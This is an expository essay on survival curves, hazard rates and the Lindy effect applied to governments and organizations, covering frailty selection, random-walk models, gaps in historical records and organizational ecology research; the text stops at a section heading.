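# Survival curves of long-lived institutions and the Lindy effect

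## What survival curves measure and what the Lindy effect claims

The Lindy effect is the claim that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on. Writers usually illustrate it with books and technologies, but it applies just as naturally to institutions. A government that has lasted a hundred years may have better prospects than a one-year-old government, if a century of survival is a mark of strength. It may have worse prospects, as an old person does compared with a young one, or its age may make no difference. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something ends, gives each of these possibilities an exact form that can be tested against the records of past institutions.

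The question now also applies to AI-backed regimes, meaning governments that rely on AI systems for work that rulers have so far needed people to do, such as surveillance, enforcement and administration. No such regime has a long history, so a forecast of its lifespan has to be based on the record of older institutions, or on an argument about which of their causes of failure AI would remove.

### The survival function and the hazard rate

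The survival function, S(t), is the share of a large group of governments that lasts beyond age t, with each government's age counted from its founding. It starts at 1 and never rises, and its graph is the survival curve. For a single government whose end date is unknown, S(t) is the probability that it lasts beyond age t.

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that a government ends at age t, given that it has lasted that long. Suppose 1,000 governments start out, 200 reach their hundredth year, and ten end during it. Those ten are 1% of the original group, but the hazard rate at that age is 5%, because only 200 governments were left. A small number of endings at high ages may just mean that few governments remained. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines the hazard rate as f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the probability density of lifespans.

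Either function fixes the other. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, 99% of the survivors get through each year, and after a century the share still standing is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or 36.6%. Cut the years into shorter and shorter steps and the product becomes an exponential:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The integral, called the cumulative hazard, is the area under the hazard curve up to age t. In the example it equals 1 after a hundred years, so the survival probability is exp(−1), or 36.8%.

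A forecast for something that already exists also needs its median remaining life, which is the further time it takes for half of those that reach the same age to end. On a survival curve, this is the horizontal distance from the present age to the age at which the curve has fallen to half its present height. It is also the time the cumulative hazard takes to grow by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

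### Constant, falling and rising hazard

When the hazard rate is a constant k, as it is for radioactive atoms, lifespans follow the exponential distribution, S(t) = exp(−kt), and age does not help predict the time left.

When the hazard rate falls with age, old things have better prospects of survival than young ones. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, whose survival function falls as a power of age: S(t) = (m/t)^α, where m is the shortest possible lifespan and the exponent α sets how steeply the curve drops. Its hazard rate is α/t, so the yearly risk halves each time age doubles. Very long lives are therefore much more common than under the exponential distribution.

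The hazard rate rises for adult humans, whose yearly risk of death grows roughly exponentially with age. In a 2012 blog post, John D. Cook uses people, atoms and technologies as examples of rising, constant and falling hazard, although he assumes the Pareto curve for technologies without testing it. Ecologists sort animal species in much the same way. They plot the survivors on a logarithmic scale, where the line is straight if the hazard is constant, bends downward if it rises, and flattens out if it falls.

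The three shapes give very different forecasts for the government that has reached its hundredth year. In the constant-hazard case, suppose the mean life is 298 years, a figure from the historical record of empires and states. The hazard rate is then 1/298, or 0.34% a year, and the median remaining life is 298 × 0.693, or about 207 years, at every age. In the falling-hazard case, suppose survival follows a Pareto curve with exponent 1. The chance of survival halves whenever age doubles, so the median remaining life at age 100 is 100 years. In the rising-hazard case, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year at founding and doubles every 25 years. By age 100 it has doubled four times, to 1.6% a year, and the median remaining life has fallen from about 108 years at founding to about 28.

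| Hazard rate | Yearly hazard at age 100 | Median remaining life at 50 | At 100 | At 200 | Chance at 100 of lasting another century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (mean life 298 years) | 0.34% | 207 years | 207 years | 207 years | 71% |
| Falling (Pareto, exponent 1) | 1% | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 50% |
| Rising (0.1% at founding, doubling every 25 years) | 1.6% | 63 years | 28 years | 2.6 years | 0.02% |

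A hazard rate can be falling and still be high. At age 100, the Pareto government's yearly risk is about three times that of the constant-hazard government, and its median remaining life does not catch up until age 207. From age 100, the constant-hazard government is more likely to last any further period of up to about 565 years. The Pareto government is more likely to last any longer period, and its chance of surviving another thousand years is about 9%, compared with 3.5% for the constant-hazard government. So data on the first century or two of institutional life may be of little help in determining how many institutions last a millennium.

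A hazard rate can also fall only so fast if everything is to end eventually. Under a Pareto curve, the cumulative hazard grows without bound, so every government eventually ends. If the hazard rate falls faster than 1/t, the cumulative hazard can level off, which, as Ord notes, leaves some chance of lasting for ever. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year at age 100 and then falls with the inverse square of age. The hazard over all future time adds up to exactly 1, so 37% of the governments that reach 100 never end. Lock-in, in which an institution or its goals would persist indefinitely with high probability, requires a much smaller total. For a 90% chance of lasting for ever, the hazard over all future time can add up to only about 0.1.

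### Where the name comes from

Lindy's was a New York delicatessen where people in show business gathered at night to discuss each other's careers. In *Lindy's Law*, an article in *The New Republic*, Goldman (1964) reported the regulars' theory that a television comedian's life expectancy is "proportional to the total amount of his exposure". The examples that follow suggest that more exposure shortened a career, although the quotation alone sounds like the modern idea. A comedian with a weekly or monthly programme had little chance of surviving beyond the first season, while one who did only specials and guest appearances might keep working into old age. The usual reading is that a comedian has a fixed stock of material and that exposure uses it up. Ord leaves open whether the regulars were describing the later principle, and the remark about weekly programmes suggests that they were not.

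The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot kept the name but reversed the idea in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). He wrote that however long a person's collected works already are, they will on average continue for an equal additional amount. When a body of work stops, he wrote, it "breaks off at precisely half of its promise".

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, extended this in *Antifragile* (2012) to everything without a natural upper limit on its lifespan, which he called the non-perishable. In his example, a book in print for forty years can expect another forty, and if it survives a further decade, another fifty. Taleb adds that every year of survival "doubles the additional life expectancy", but this contradicts his own figures, in which ten years of survival add ten years. He took long survival as a sign of robustness and said that non-perishable things age in reverse.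 A falling hazard rate does not establish this causal claim, since a group's hazard rate can also fall merely because its frailer members end first.

Taleb's distinction between perishable and non-perishable things is doubtful too. Ord points to the many insects, frogs and grasses whose hazard rate falls over a large part of their lives. They are as perishable as humans, yet over those ages their expected remaining life increases as they get older. Bodily decay may eventually push the hazard rate up again, so the effect can hold over one range of ages and fail over another. To tell whether it holds for governments, one needs their hazard rate at each age, and deciding whether they count as perishable would help little.

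### Broad and narrow versions

The term "Lindy effect" has at least two senses. In the broad sense, expected or median remaining life rises with age. Any steadily falling hazard rate produces this pattern, and a constant hazard rate is the borderline case. The broad sense is also Taleb's stated position, since a footnote of his treats future life expectancy that exactly equals age as a special case. In *Lindy's Law*, the physicist Iddo Eliazar (2017) calls the general pattern "anti-aging".

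In the narrow sense, remaining life is a fixed multiple of age, as in Mandelbrot's sentence and Taleb's example of the book. This is a much stronger claim because it determines the whole shape of the survival curve. Suppose the mean remaining life at age t is always pt. It also equals the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by S(t). Setting these two expressions equal and differentiating gives a hazard rate of (1 + 1/p)/t, which is that of a Pareto distribution with exponent α = 1 + 1/p. If p is 1, so that mean remaining life equals current age, the exponent is 2.

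*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) works through this argument, adapted from Eliazar, in a study of how long detectable signs of extraterrestrial technology might last. The paper uses the exponent of the density of lifespans, which is one higher than that of the survival function, so a mean remaining life equal to age corresponds to an exponent of 3 in its notation and 2 in Ord's.

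The median version gives a different exponent. If half of those alive at age t are always gone by age (1 + q)t, then (1 + q)^α = 2, so α = ln 2 / ln(1 + q). When median remaining life equals age, q = 1 and α = 1.

No single curve can satisfy both conditions. With exponent 2, a government aged 100 has a mean remaining life of 100 years but a median of only 41, because a few extremely long lives pull the average up. With exponent 1, the median is 100 years and the mean is infinite, because the tail shrinks too slowly. The years between ages 100 and 200 contribute 69 years to the average, the years between 200 and 400 contribute another 69, and each further doubling contributes the same again. The chance that the government reaches age 1,000 is 10% with exponent 1 and 1% with exponent 2, so anyone who says it will probably last "about as long again" has to specify whether they are referring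 to the median or the mean.

The mean lifespan can be infinite even if no government lives forever. Ord worries that such a mean depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any on record, which an unmodelled cause of failure could prevent. The median depends much less on these extreme lifespans, so it is the safer measure for institutions. He still advises caution when the starting age is very large, because the pattern may hold only within some range of ages.

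The pure Pareto curve also doesn't allow anything to end before the minimum age m, but many governments fall in their first year. A Pareto distribution of the second kind fixes this by shifting the curve to start at age zero. With exponent 1 and a shift of 20 years, for example, a new government has a median remaining life of 20 years, and that median rises by one year for each year it survives. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, a paper in *Operations Research*, presents this type of distribution as the only one whose median remaining life rises in a straight line with age, and illustrates it with data on the duration of strikes. Some curves that ripple around it in a regular way also have this property. The shifted curve satisfies the broad definition at all ages, but comes close to the narrow one only at ages much greater than 20 years.

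Ord also distinguishes between an empirical and an epistemic Lindy effect. The empirical effect is a property of recorded lifespans, and data can refute it. The epistemic effect is a property of somebody's estimates. A person who knows little about a government except its age may reasonably expect an older one to have more years left, even if nobody has shown that governments as a group have a falling hazard rate. When the distribution of lifespans is known for certain, either both effects hold or neither does. Otherwise, the estimate should change as one learns more. For example, a century-old government that has just lost control of its army should not get the same forecast as century-old governments in general. Cook makes the same point about technologies. His formula assumes that survival to the present age is the only information, so evidence that a technology is already in decline has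 to be included too.

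## Why a group's failure rate can fall although no member grows stronger

A group's hazard rate may fall because its members grow stronger, as Taleb supposed, or only because the frail ones fail early. Gaps in the historical record can distort the curve further. The cause matters when applying the record to a new case. Supporting a weak government for a century would make it safer if governments grow stronger with age, but would leave it as weak as on its first day if the rate falls only because weak governments fail first.

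### Institutions that do grow stronger

A new government may not know which generals are loyal, and it may have an empty treasury and no foreign allies. Over decades it can replace disloyal generals, save money and sign treaties, and more people come to depend on it for jobs and pensions. A failed harvest that would have toppled it in its third year may do little damage in its eightieth. Ord lists this strengthening as one possible source of a falling hazard rate, and his examples include an institution that learns from past stresses.

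Suppose every government has a hazard rate of 1/(20 + t) at age t. The yearly risk of failure is 5% at founding, 2.5% at age 20 and 0.83% at age 100, so each individual government is safer at 100 than it was at 20. The share that survives to age t is 20/(20 + t), which is the shifted Pareto curve from the earlier example.

Institutions also accumulate debts, enemies and rules that nobody can repeal, all of which raise the hazard rate. An institution can grow stronger in some ways while it deteriorates in others, and its hazard rate reflects only the net effect.

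### Selection among unequal members

Suppose 2,000 institutions start on the same day and their hazard rates never change. Half are frail, with a hazard rate of 2% a year, and half are robust, with a rate of 0.2%. The group's hazard rate at any age is the average over the surviving institutions, so it depends on how many of each type remain.

| Age | Frail institutions left | Robust institutions left | Group's yearly hazard | Group's median remaining life |
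|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.10% | 90 years |
| 50 | 368 | 905 | 0.72% | 183 years |
| 100 | 135 | 819 | 0.46% | 271 years |
| 200 | 18 | 670 | 0.25% | 333 years |
| 500 | 0 | 368 | 0.20% | 347 years |

The group shows a broad Lindy effect for several centuries, although no member ever does. A frail institution has a median remaining life of 35 years at every age, and a robust one has 347. The group's hazard rate falls only through a selection effect, because frail institutions tend to fail first and leave a larger share of robust ones. The fall ends once the frail institutions are gone, since the group's hazard rate cannot drop below that of its most robust members.

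*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives an example about released prisoners. Their rate of reoffending falls with time since release, which could happen even if no prisoner gradually reforms. The prisoners might consist of two groups with constant hazard rates, one already reformed and the other incorrigible. If 80% are incorrigible with a rate of 0.06 and the rest have a rate of 0.01, the overall rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

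Selection can also produce more complicated curves. Vaupel and Yashin mix one group with a constant, high hazard rate and another whose hazard rate starts low and climbs steadily. The combined rate falls at first, as the high-risk members fail, and then rises. Anyone who stopped watching early would see only the fall, although no member's risk ever fell. In another of their examples, both groups have exponentially rising hazard rates, yet the combined rate rises, drops suddenly as the frailer group dies out within a few years, and then rises again. A dip in the failure rate of middle-aged institutions therefore need not mean that individual institutions become safer at that age.

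Comparisons between groups can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a second set of 2,000 institutions operates in a harsher setting, where the frail half has a hazard rate of 4% a year and the robust half still has 0.2%. This group begins with a hazard rate of 2.1%, nearly twice that of the first group. By age 100 it has lost almost all its frail members, and its hazard rate is 0.28%, compared with 0.46% in the gentler setting. An observer who looked only at the century-old survivors would conclude that the harsh setting makes institutions stronger. Demographers have found many such crossovers between human populations, and Vaupel and Yashin suggest that selection partly explains some of them, along with misreported ages and differences in lifestyle.

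Whether a group shows a Lindy effect may also depend on how broadly one defines the group. Taleb held that the effect applies at every level of detail, to each model of car as well as to cars in general. Ord gives radioactive isotopes as a counterexample. The decay rate of a mixed sample falls over time because the less stable isotopes disappear first, but each isotope on its own decays at a constant rate. Likewise, all states taken together might show a strong Lindy effect that disappears among states of a single type, if most of the differences in robustness are between types.

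### A continuous range of hazard rates

Real institutions would not fall neatly into two groups. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, developed life tables for populations whose members differ in their endowment for long life. In what demographers now call frailty models, each member's hazard rate is a common curve multiplied by that member's frailty, a factor the observer usually cannot see.

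In the simplest case the common curve is flat, so each institution has its own constant hazard rate k. Suppose that k follows a gamma distribution among newly founded institutions, with density proportional to k^(a−1) e^(−bk) for positive k. The average hazard rate is a/b, and a smaller a means that hazard rates vary more relative to that average.

An institution with hazard rate k reaches age t with probability e^(−kt). Multiplying the density by this probability gives the mix of hazard rates among the survivors:

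k^(a−1) e^(−bk) × e^(−kt) = k^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)k)

This is another gamma density, with b + t in place of b, so the survivors' average hazard rate is a/(b + t). Averaging e^(−kt) over the original distribution gives the survival function:

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a and h(t) = a/(b + t)

The result is again a shifted Pareto curve, with a median remaining life of (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1). With a = 1 and b = 20, the group's hazard rate is 1/(20 + t), the same as for the governments that learned, saved and found allies, even though no government in this version does any of these things.

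Unlike the two-group mixture, the gamma group has a hazard rate that keeps falling forever, because the gamma distribution includes institutions with hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. A finite record cannot show whether such institutions exist. A few centuries of data can show that the frail institutions have failed, but are little help in determining whether the best survivors face a yearly risk of 0.1% or 0.001%, and forecasts for the next several thousand years depend on that difference.

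### Uncertainty about a single institution

The same mathematics applies to one institution whose hazard rate nobody knows. Ord supposes that the hazard rate is some constant k, and that the forecaster considers every value between 0 and a maximum K equally likely. Averaging e^(−kt) over these values gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt)

As t grows, the exponential term approaches zero and leaves 1/(Kt), a Pareto tail with exponent 1. The estimated hazard rate approaches 1/t, and the median remaining life approaches the institution's current age. Laplace's rule of succession, two centuries older, averages over unknown rates in the same way.

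If K is 10% a year, the estimated hazard rate falls from 5% at founding to 4.2% after ten years and 1% after a hundred, although the institution itself has not changed. With a hazard rate of 10%, it would have had only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving the century, compared with a 90% chance at 0.1%. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against the high values. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness, as opposed to a causal one. Nicholas Dorsch (2026), in a blog post also called *The Lindy Effect*, updates a gamma distribution instead of a uniform one, so each year of survival adds one to the parameter b. He warns that the model does not hold for things such as cars, whose hazard rate changes as they wear out.

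Ord's most surprising result is that some kinds of wear do not remove the effect. Suppose the hazard rate at age t is kt^β, which rises with age if β is positive, and that k is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to K. For large t,

S(t) ≈ (β + 1)/(K t^(β+1))

This is a Pareto tail with exponent β + 1. If β is 1, an institution's hazard rate doubles between ages 100 and 200. Even for a forecaster who knows this, the median remaining life rises from about 41 years at age 100 to about 83 years at age 200, once survival has ruled out high values of k. The institution is getting weaker, but its survival shows that it was sturdy from the start, which raises the forecast more than the weakening lowers it. The Lindy effect shrinks as β grows. When β is 3, the median remaining life is only 19% of the present age.

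One of two limits Ord identifies is that the effect fades if the hazard rate has a floor above zero. Suppose every institution faces at least a 0.2% yearly risk of some disaster that no preparation can prevent, and that its hazard rate, k, could lie anywhere between that floor and 10%. The estimated hazard rate is then roughly 0.2% plus 1/t, where t is the institution's age in years. It is 1.2% at age 100 and 0.3% at age 1,000, and the median remaining life can never rise above 347 years. Eventually the forecaster has almost nothing more to learn from an institution's survival, and the remaining risk is effectively constant.

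The effect also fails if the hazard rate rises exponentially. Vaupel and Yashin show in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* that if members' frailties follow a gamma distribution, the group's hazard rate then climbs more and more slowly and levels off. Suppose a is 1 and the average founder has the rising hazard rate of the earlier example, 1.6% a year at age 100. Every member's hazard rate doubles every 25 years. The average founder's hazard rate would be 26% at age 200 if it lived that long, but the group's is only 1.0% at age 100 and 2.5% at age 200, and it never exceeds 2.8%. The group's median remaining life settles at 25 years, which is also the doubling time. A researcher who had data only on the oldest members would see a nearly constant hazard rate and might conclude that age made no difference to them.

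### A random walk towards a barrier

Robustness can rise and fall over time. Taleb's *Lindy as a Distance from an Absorbing Barrier* (2024) explains the effect in terms of how far something is from the point at which it ends. Ord, discussing a 2021 version of the idea, describes a model in which everything starts with the same robustness. That level then drifts up and down at random with no overall trend, and life ends when it first falls below a minimum. For a government, the level might represent its money and political support combined.

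The mathematics of such walks is standard in physics. *Survival Probability of Random Walks and Lévy Flights on a Semi-Infinite Line* (2017) sets out how the chance of not yet having hit the barrier falls at late times as a power of time. In this model the exponent is 1/2, so half of those alive at age t are still alive at age 4t, and the median remaining life is three times the present age. This is a much stronger Lindy effect than Mandelbrot's or Taleb's original rule.

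The multiple of three holds only after the walk has run for some time. Suppose a government starts ten units above the barrier and typically moves by one unit a year. It is almost certain to survive its first few years because the barrier is too far away to reach that quickly. The hazard rate then rises to a peak of about 0.5% a year around age 40, and declines to 0.35% at age 100 and 0.11% at age 400. The median remaining life is about 410 years at age 100, and about 1,300 at age 400. Old governments have good prospects in this model because most of those that drifted downwards have already ended, so the survivors tend to be far from the barrier. Age itself does not protect them, since an old government that has fallen back to ten units has the same prospects as a new one.

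The model has attracted some interest as an account of organizations. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that random variation can explain patterns that scholars had credited to systematic causes, and cites a 1991 model by Daniel Levinthal as one example. But the strong Lindy effect assumes that robustness can grow without limit and never collapses all at once, and both assumptions look doubtful for institutions.

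If robustness has a ceiling, the margin of safety does not keep growing with age. *Extremal statistics for a one-dimensional Brownian motion with a reflective boundary* (2023) gives the survival function for a walk between a wall that reflects it and a barrier that ends it. This function is a sum of exponentials, and after enough time only the slowest-decaying one matters. With a ceiling at 20 units, the hazard rate of the government in the example levels off at about 0.31% a year, and its median remaining life levels off at about 225 years.

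Sudden losses have a similar effect. Hod (2024), in *Survival probabilities in the Sisyphus random walk model with absorbing traps*, studies a walker that returns to its starting point at random moments. The walker's probability of survival then decays exponentially in the long run. A government that could at any time lose its accumulated money and support in a single crisis, and have to start over, would be in much the same situation.

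Even a slight trend greatly changes long-run survival. If robustness rises by a tenth of a unit a year on average, 86% of the governments that start at ten units never reach the barrier. If it falls by a tenth of a unit a year, all of them eventually do, and the hazard rate of the oldest settles near 0.5% a year. Random movements would hide a trend this small over a few decades, so a short record would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

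### Gaps in the record

Everything above assumes that researchers know when each institution began and ended, and that none is missing. Historical datasets rarely come close to this.

The easiest problem to handle is censoring, which arises because a university that still exists has a known age but no known lifespan. Suppose a dataset has ten institutions with the same constant hazard rate, of which six ended after a combined 600 years and four still exist after a combined 1,400. Six endings in 2,000 years of exposure give an estimated hazard rate of 0.3% a year. Leaving out the four survivors gives six endings in 600 years, or 1%, and counting them as having ended today gives 0.5%. Survival analysis avoids both mistakes by including the survivors' years without counting them as endings. Because survivors are often the oldest institutions in the data, both mistakes also tend to distort the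 shape of the curve by exaggerating the hazard rate most at high ages.

Left truncation biases the results more, because the missing institutions do not appear in the data at all. A kingdom that lasted eight years may have had no time to mint coins or attract a chronicler. In the invented example below, 1,000 kingdoms have a constant 20% chance of ending in each 25-year period. Historians know of 10% of those that ended in their first 25 years, 40% of those that ended in the next 25, 80% of those that ended between ages 50 and 75, and all of those that lasted longer.

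| Age | Kingdoms alive at start | Ended | True chance of ending | Known kingdoms alive at start | Known to have ended | Apparent chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 698 | 20 | 3% |
| 25–50 | 800 | 160 | 20% | 678 | 64 | 9% |
| 50–75 | 640 | 128 | 20% | 614 | 102 | 17% |
| 75–100 | 512 | 102 | 20% | 512 | 102 | 20% |

The apparent risk rises almost sevenfold over the century, although age makes no difference to any kingdom's actual risk. This happens because the historians have counted the early years of the kingdoms that survived but missed most of the kingdoms that failed in those years. To correct this, they would need to count each kingdom only from the age at which they would have known about its fall. If a kingdom reliably enters the chronicles at age 75, its first 75 years should not count as years of exposure.

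*Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* (2021), a post on Taleb's blog Fooled by Randomness, criticises a study of long-lived athletes for a version of this mistake. The study compared the lifespans of the first men to run a mile in under four minutes with life expectancy at birth in their home countries. The runners had all survived childhood, so they should have lived longer than the average newborn whether or not running improved their health.

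Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by finding the missing cases. Stanford GSB describes how organizational ecologists, who study organizations much as biologists study populations, try to list every firm in an industry. A history of Ford and Chevrolet would leave out the more than 1,600 firms that entered the American car industry between 1900 and 1920 and later disappeared. Complete lists are much harder to compile for ancient kingdoms than for modern manufacturers.

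Long-lived institutions are also more likely to appear in a sample drawn at a particular moment, an effect called length-biased sampling. A state that lasts 400 years is four times as likely to be standing in a randomly chosen year as one that lasts 100. If states have a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, their mean lifespan is 100 years, but the mean full lifespan of the states standing at any given moment is 200. Anyone who followed these states to their end and then treated them as an ordinary sample would again find a hazard rate that rises with age. It would start near zero, reach 0.5% at age 100 and approach the true 1% only at much greater ages. In the earlier mixture of frail and robust institutions, if both types had always been founded at equal rates, a snapshot would contain ten robust institutions for every frail one.

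Selection can hide real ageing, and a record that omits early failures can make institutions appear to age when they don't. These opposite effects may roughly cancel out when both are present, so a flat failure rate in a historical dataset is weaker evidence that the true rate is constant than it looks.

### Telling strengthening from selection

Even a complete and accurate list of lifespans is usually not enough to tell strengthening from selection. The survival curve 20/(20 + t) could equally come from a group whose members all improve in the same way or from one whose members differ and never improve. Vaupel and Yashin point out that any group's survival curve could come from identical members who all follow that curve. More lifespan data would only make the estimate of the curve more precise.

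If all one knows about a government is that it belongs to this group and is a century old, its median remaining life is 120 years, whether the failure rate fell because governments strengthen with age or because the frail ones failed first. The cause matters when predicting what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose an outside power protects every new government from collapse for its first hundred years and then withdraws. If governments strengthen with age regardless of the protection, their hazard rate is then 0.83%. If the fall was entirely due to selection, all the frail governments are still there, and the hazard rate is 5%.

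The economist James Heckman studied the same problem in people's work histories. Someone's past experience may appear to affect their future only because it reflects lasting traits that the researcher has not measured. Heckman called this "spurious state dependence". A later paper, Heckman (1991), *Identifying the Hand of the Past*, is about distinguishing it from a real effect of past experience.

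One way to test whether selection explains a falling hazard rate is to measure the traits that might make institutions robust. If large, rich states with few neighbours last longer, one can compare old and young states that were equally large, rich and isolated when they were founded. If the hazard rate still falls with age, selection on those traits cannot explain it, though selection on an unmeasured trait might. The traits should be measured at the founding, since wealth at age 200 could be a result of having survived.

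Archaeologists who study skeletons have the same difficulty. Yaussy, Marklein and colleagues (2024), in *Frailty or resilience*, estimated how ten markers on skeletons from medieval London cemeteries related to the risk of death, and used the results to build indices of frailty and resilience. Disease takes time to mark bone, so a skeleton with such a mark may belong to a person strong enough to have lived with the disease, while a frailer person died before the bone could change. A state with a long list of past invasions may likewise be good at surviving them.

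Another approach is to compare repeated spells of the same institution. Ord suggests that one could distinguish the explanations by inspecting individual objects closely or by running repeated experiments on a single object. Something similar occasionally happens in history, as when a party loses power and regains it, or a country has several periods of democracy. If some countries have only short periods and others only long ones, lasting differences between countries probably matter. If the hazard rate falls during each period within the same country and returns to its old level when a new period begins, strengthening becomes more plausible. But few institutions end and start again, and when one does, the people running it may have learned from the first spell, so the spells are less comparable.

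A frailty model can also estimate how unequal the members are, along with the hazard curve they share. When each institution has only one lifespan and there are no measured traits, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution of frailty. Vaupel and Yashin calculate the ratio of an average founding member's hazard rate to the group's when only 5% of the group is left. With the average frailty set at 1 and its variance at 2, the ratio is 400 if frailties follow a gamma distribution, 99 if Weibull and about 8 if log-normal. The same lifespans could therefore give very different estimates of how quickly individual members were ageing.

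### What a rising hazard rate implies

A rising hazard rate is easier to interpret than a falling one. At any age, the rate at which the group's hazard is changing equals

(average change in the survivors' own hazard rates) − (variance of the survivors' hazard rates)

A variance is never negative, so selection can only lower the group's hazard rate relative to those of its members. If the group's hazard rate is rising, the hazard rates of its surviving members must on average be rising at least as fast. Vaupel and colleagues therefore conclude that methods that ignore differences in frailty underestimate how quickly individuals age.

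Selection can hide ageing altogether. In the mixture of institutions with hazard rates of 2% and 0.2%, the variance of the rates at founding is 0.000081, so selection initially lowers the group's hazard rate by about 0.008 percentage points a year. If every member's hazard rate rose by that amount each year, the group's curve would start out flat, even though a robust institution's yearly risk would go from 0.2% to about 1% in a century. So a falling group hazard rate is compatible with members that are strengthening, staying the same or ageing slowly, whereas a rising one means that at least some members are ageing.

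This argument requires the rise to be real, so researchers first need to check that the record isn't missing short-lived cases. They also need to follow the same institutions from their founding, because comparisons between generations can mislead, as Vaupel and Yashin show. When medicine saves frail children, more frail people reach old age, and death rates among the old can go up even though nobody's health has got worse. Similarly, an international order that protects weak new states could later make the failure rate of century-old states higher than in earlier generations, whose weak states fell before reaching that age. A bad period in history can also look like ageing if most of the institutions in a dataset were founded at about the same time and were old when it began.

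A real rise in the hazard rate also need not mean that anything has decayed. In the random-walk model, the rate rises for the first few decades because every government starts at a safe distance from the barrier and some then wander towards it. Vaupel and Yashin take another example from reliability engineering, a machine with a backup component. Its political counterpart would be a regime that survives as long as either the army or the ruling party supports it. Suppose the army has a constant 10% yearly hazard of abandoning the regime for good, and the party, independently, a constant 5%. The regime's hazard rate is zero at founding, since both would have to leave at once. It peaks at about 5.5% around age 29 and then falls towards 5%, because most surviving regimes have by then lost the army and depend on the party alone.

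## How failure rates change with age in studied populations of organizations

Since the early 1980s, organizational ecologists have estimated hazard rates by age for many kinds of organization. They choose one kind in one place, such as credit unions in New York City, and try to date every founding and failure. The hazard rate at a given age is the number of failures at that age divided by the total time that all the organizations, including those still open, were observed at that age. A regression can then compare organizations that differ in age but are alike in other ways, such as size or number of competitors.

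This research assumes that organizations are slow to change after their founding, so a population changes mainly because some organizations appear and others disappear (Singh and Lumsden, 1990, *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*). The hazard rate is therefore central to the field, but researchers disagree about how it changes with age. *Firm strategy and age dependence* (Henderson, 1999) lists three rival predictions: the hazard rate falls throughout life, rises at first and then falls, or rises with age.

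### The liability of newness

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations are especially likely to fail, and called this the liability of newness. Their members are often strangers who have to learn new jobs and how to work together. New organizations also have to win customers from competitors those customers already know. Freeman, Carroll and Hannan tested the idea in 1983 and found that the hazard rate fell steadily with age.

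In 1984, Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered another explanation for why older organizations fail less often. They argued that modern societies favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Both abilities depend on settled routines, which take time to develop. But the routines that protect an old organization also make it harder to change, which could become a weakness if its surroundings change.

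By 1990, Singh and Lumsden judged that most of the evidence supported the liability of newness, but noted that the age pattern differed between populations and could change when researchers accounted for other traits. They added that a population's failure rate could also fall with age just because weaker organizations fail first. In 1988, Hannan had allowed for unmeasured differences between organizations and still found a hazard rate that fell with age. This is some evidence that organizations really do get stronger as they age, although such estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution of frailty.

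Some of the variation between populations may come from differences in what organizations need to get started. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, contrasts trade associations with technology startups. A new trade association may work out of a member's office and need little money, so its early risk of failure is modest and can't fall much with age. A technology startup has to raise large sums and announce a product, and its backers may leave at the first sign of weakness. Consistent with this, a 1994 study of trade associations by Howard Aldrich and colleagues found only a slight decline in the hazard rate with age.

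Most tests of Stinchcombe's idea also missed the period that concerned him most, because they relied on registers of established firms, which leave out ventures that collapse while their founders are still organizing them. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 and identified 1,214 who were just starting a business. Later interviews recorded the month in which these founders took steps such as buying materials or earning their first revenue. Yang and Aldrich found a much higher risk of failure early in a venture's life than earlier research had.

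The survey also suggests that organizations grow stronger, rather than survivors having had better traits from the start. Only a few of the conditions at founding lowered the risk of failure. Founders' later actions had a much larger effect, especially raising more money, establishing routines and gaining recognition from outsiders. These results held after Yang and Aldrich controlled for financial performance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because founders may invest more in ventures they have private reasons to expect to succeed.

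### The liability of adolescence

A new organization with enough money can survive for a while even if it is doing badly. Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, and Fichman and Levinthal (1991) developed this point into what researchers call the liability of adolescence. The hazard rate starts low because founders bring savings and the goodwill of their supporters. It rises as these run out, then falls among the organizations that have found new sources of support.

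The failure rate peaks later when firms start with more resources. A firm that starts with $600,000 and loses $25,000 a month can last two years, while one that starts with $150,000 and loses money at the same rate can last six months. In a population that contains both, failures will be spread over a longer period than one would expect from either firm's accounts. Ruef cites an estimate from 2000 that more than half of internet startups would use up their capital within two years.

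He also points out that the hazard rate can peak for reasons other than dwindling resources. Many new ventures take months or years to hire employees or deliver their first product, and each of these steps can expose a weakness in the idea or in the people running it. If the riskiest steps come in the second year, failures will be most common around then, however much money is left. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know when each organization took these steps and how much money it had at the time.

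According to Yang and Aldrich, researchers on both sides agreed that the death rate declines in the long term, and disagreed mainly about the first few months. The records are also worst for those months, and a register that omits most of the earliest failures will make the death rate appear to start low. The choice of starting date creates a related problem because, as Singh and Lumsden note, researchers usually date a founding from the start of operations or from formal incorporation. A brewery that took two years to plan therefore enters the data at age zero on opening day, and abandoned plans never enter it.

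### Obsolescence and senescence

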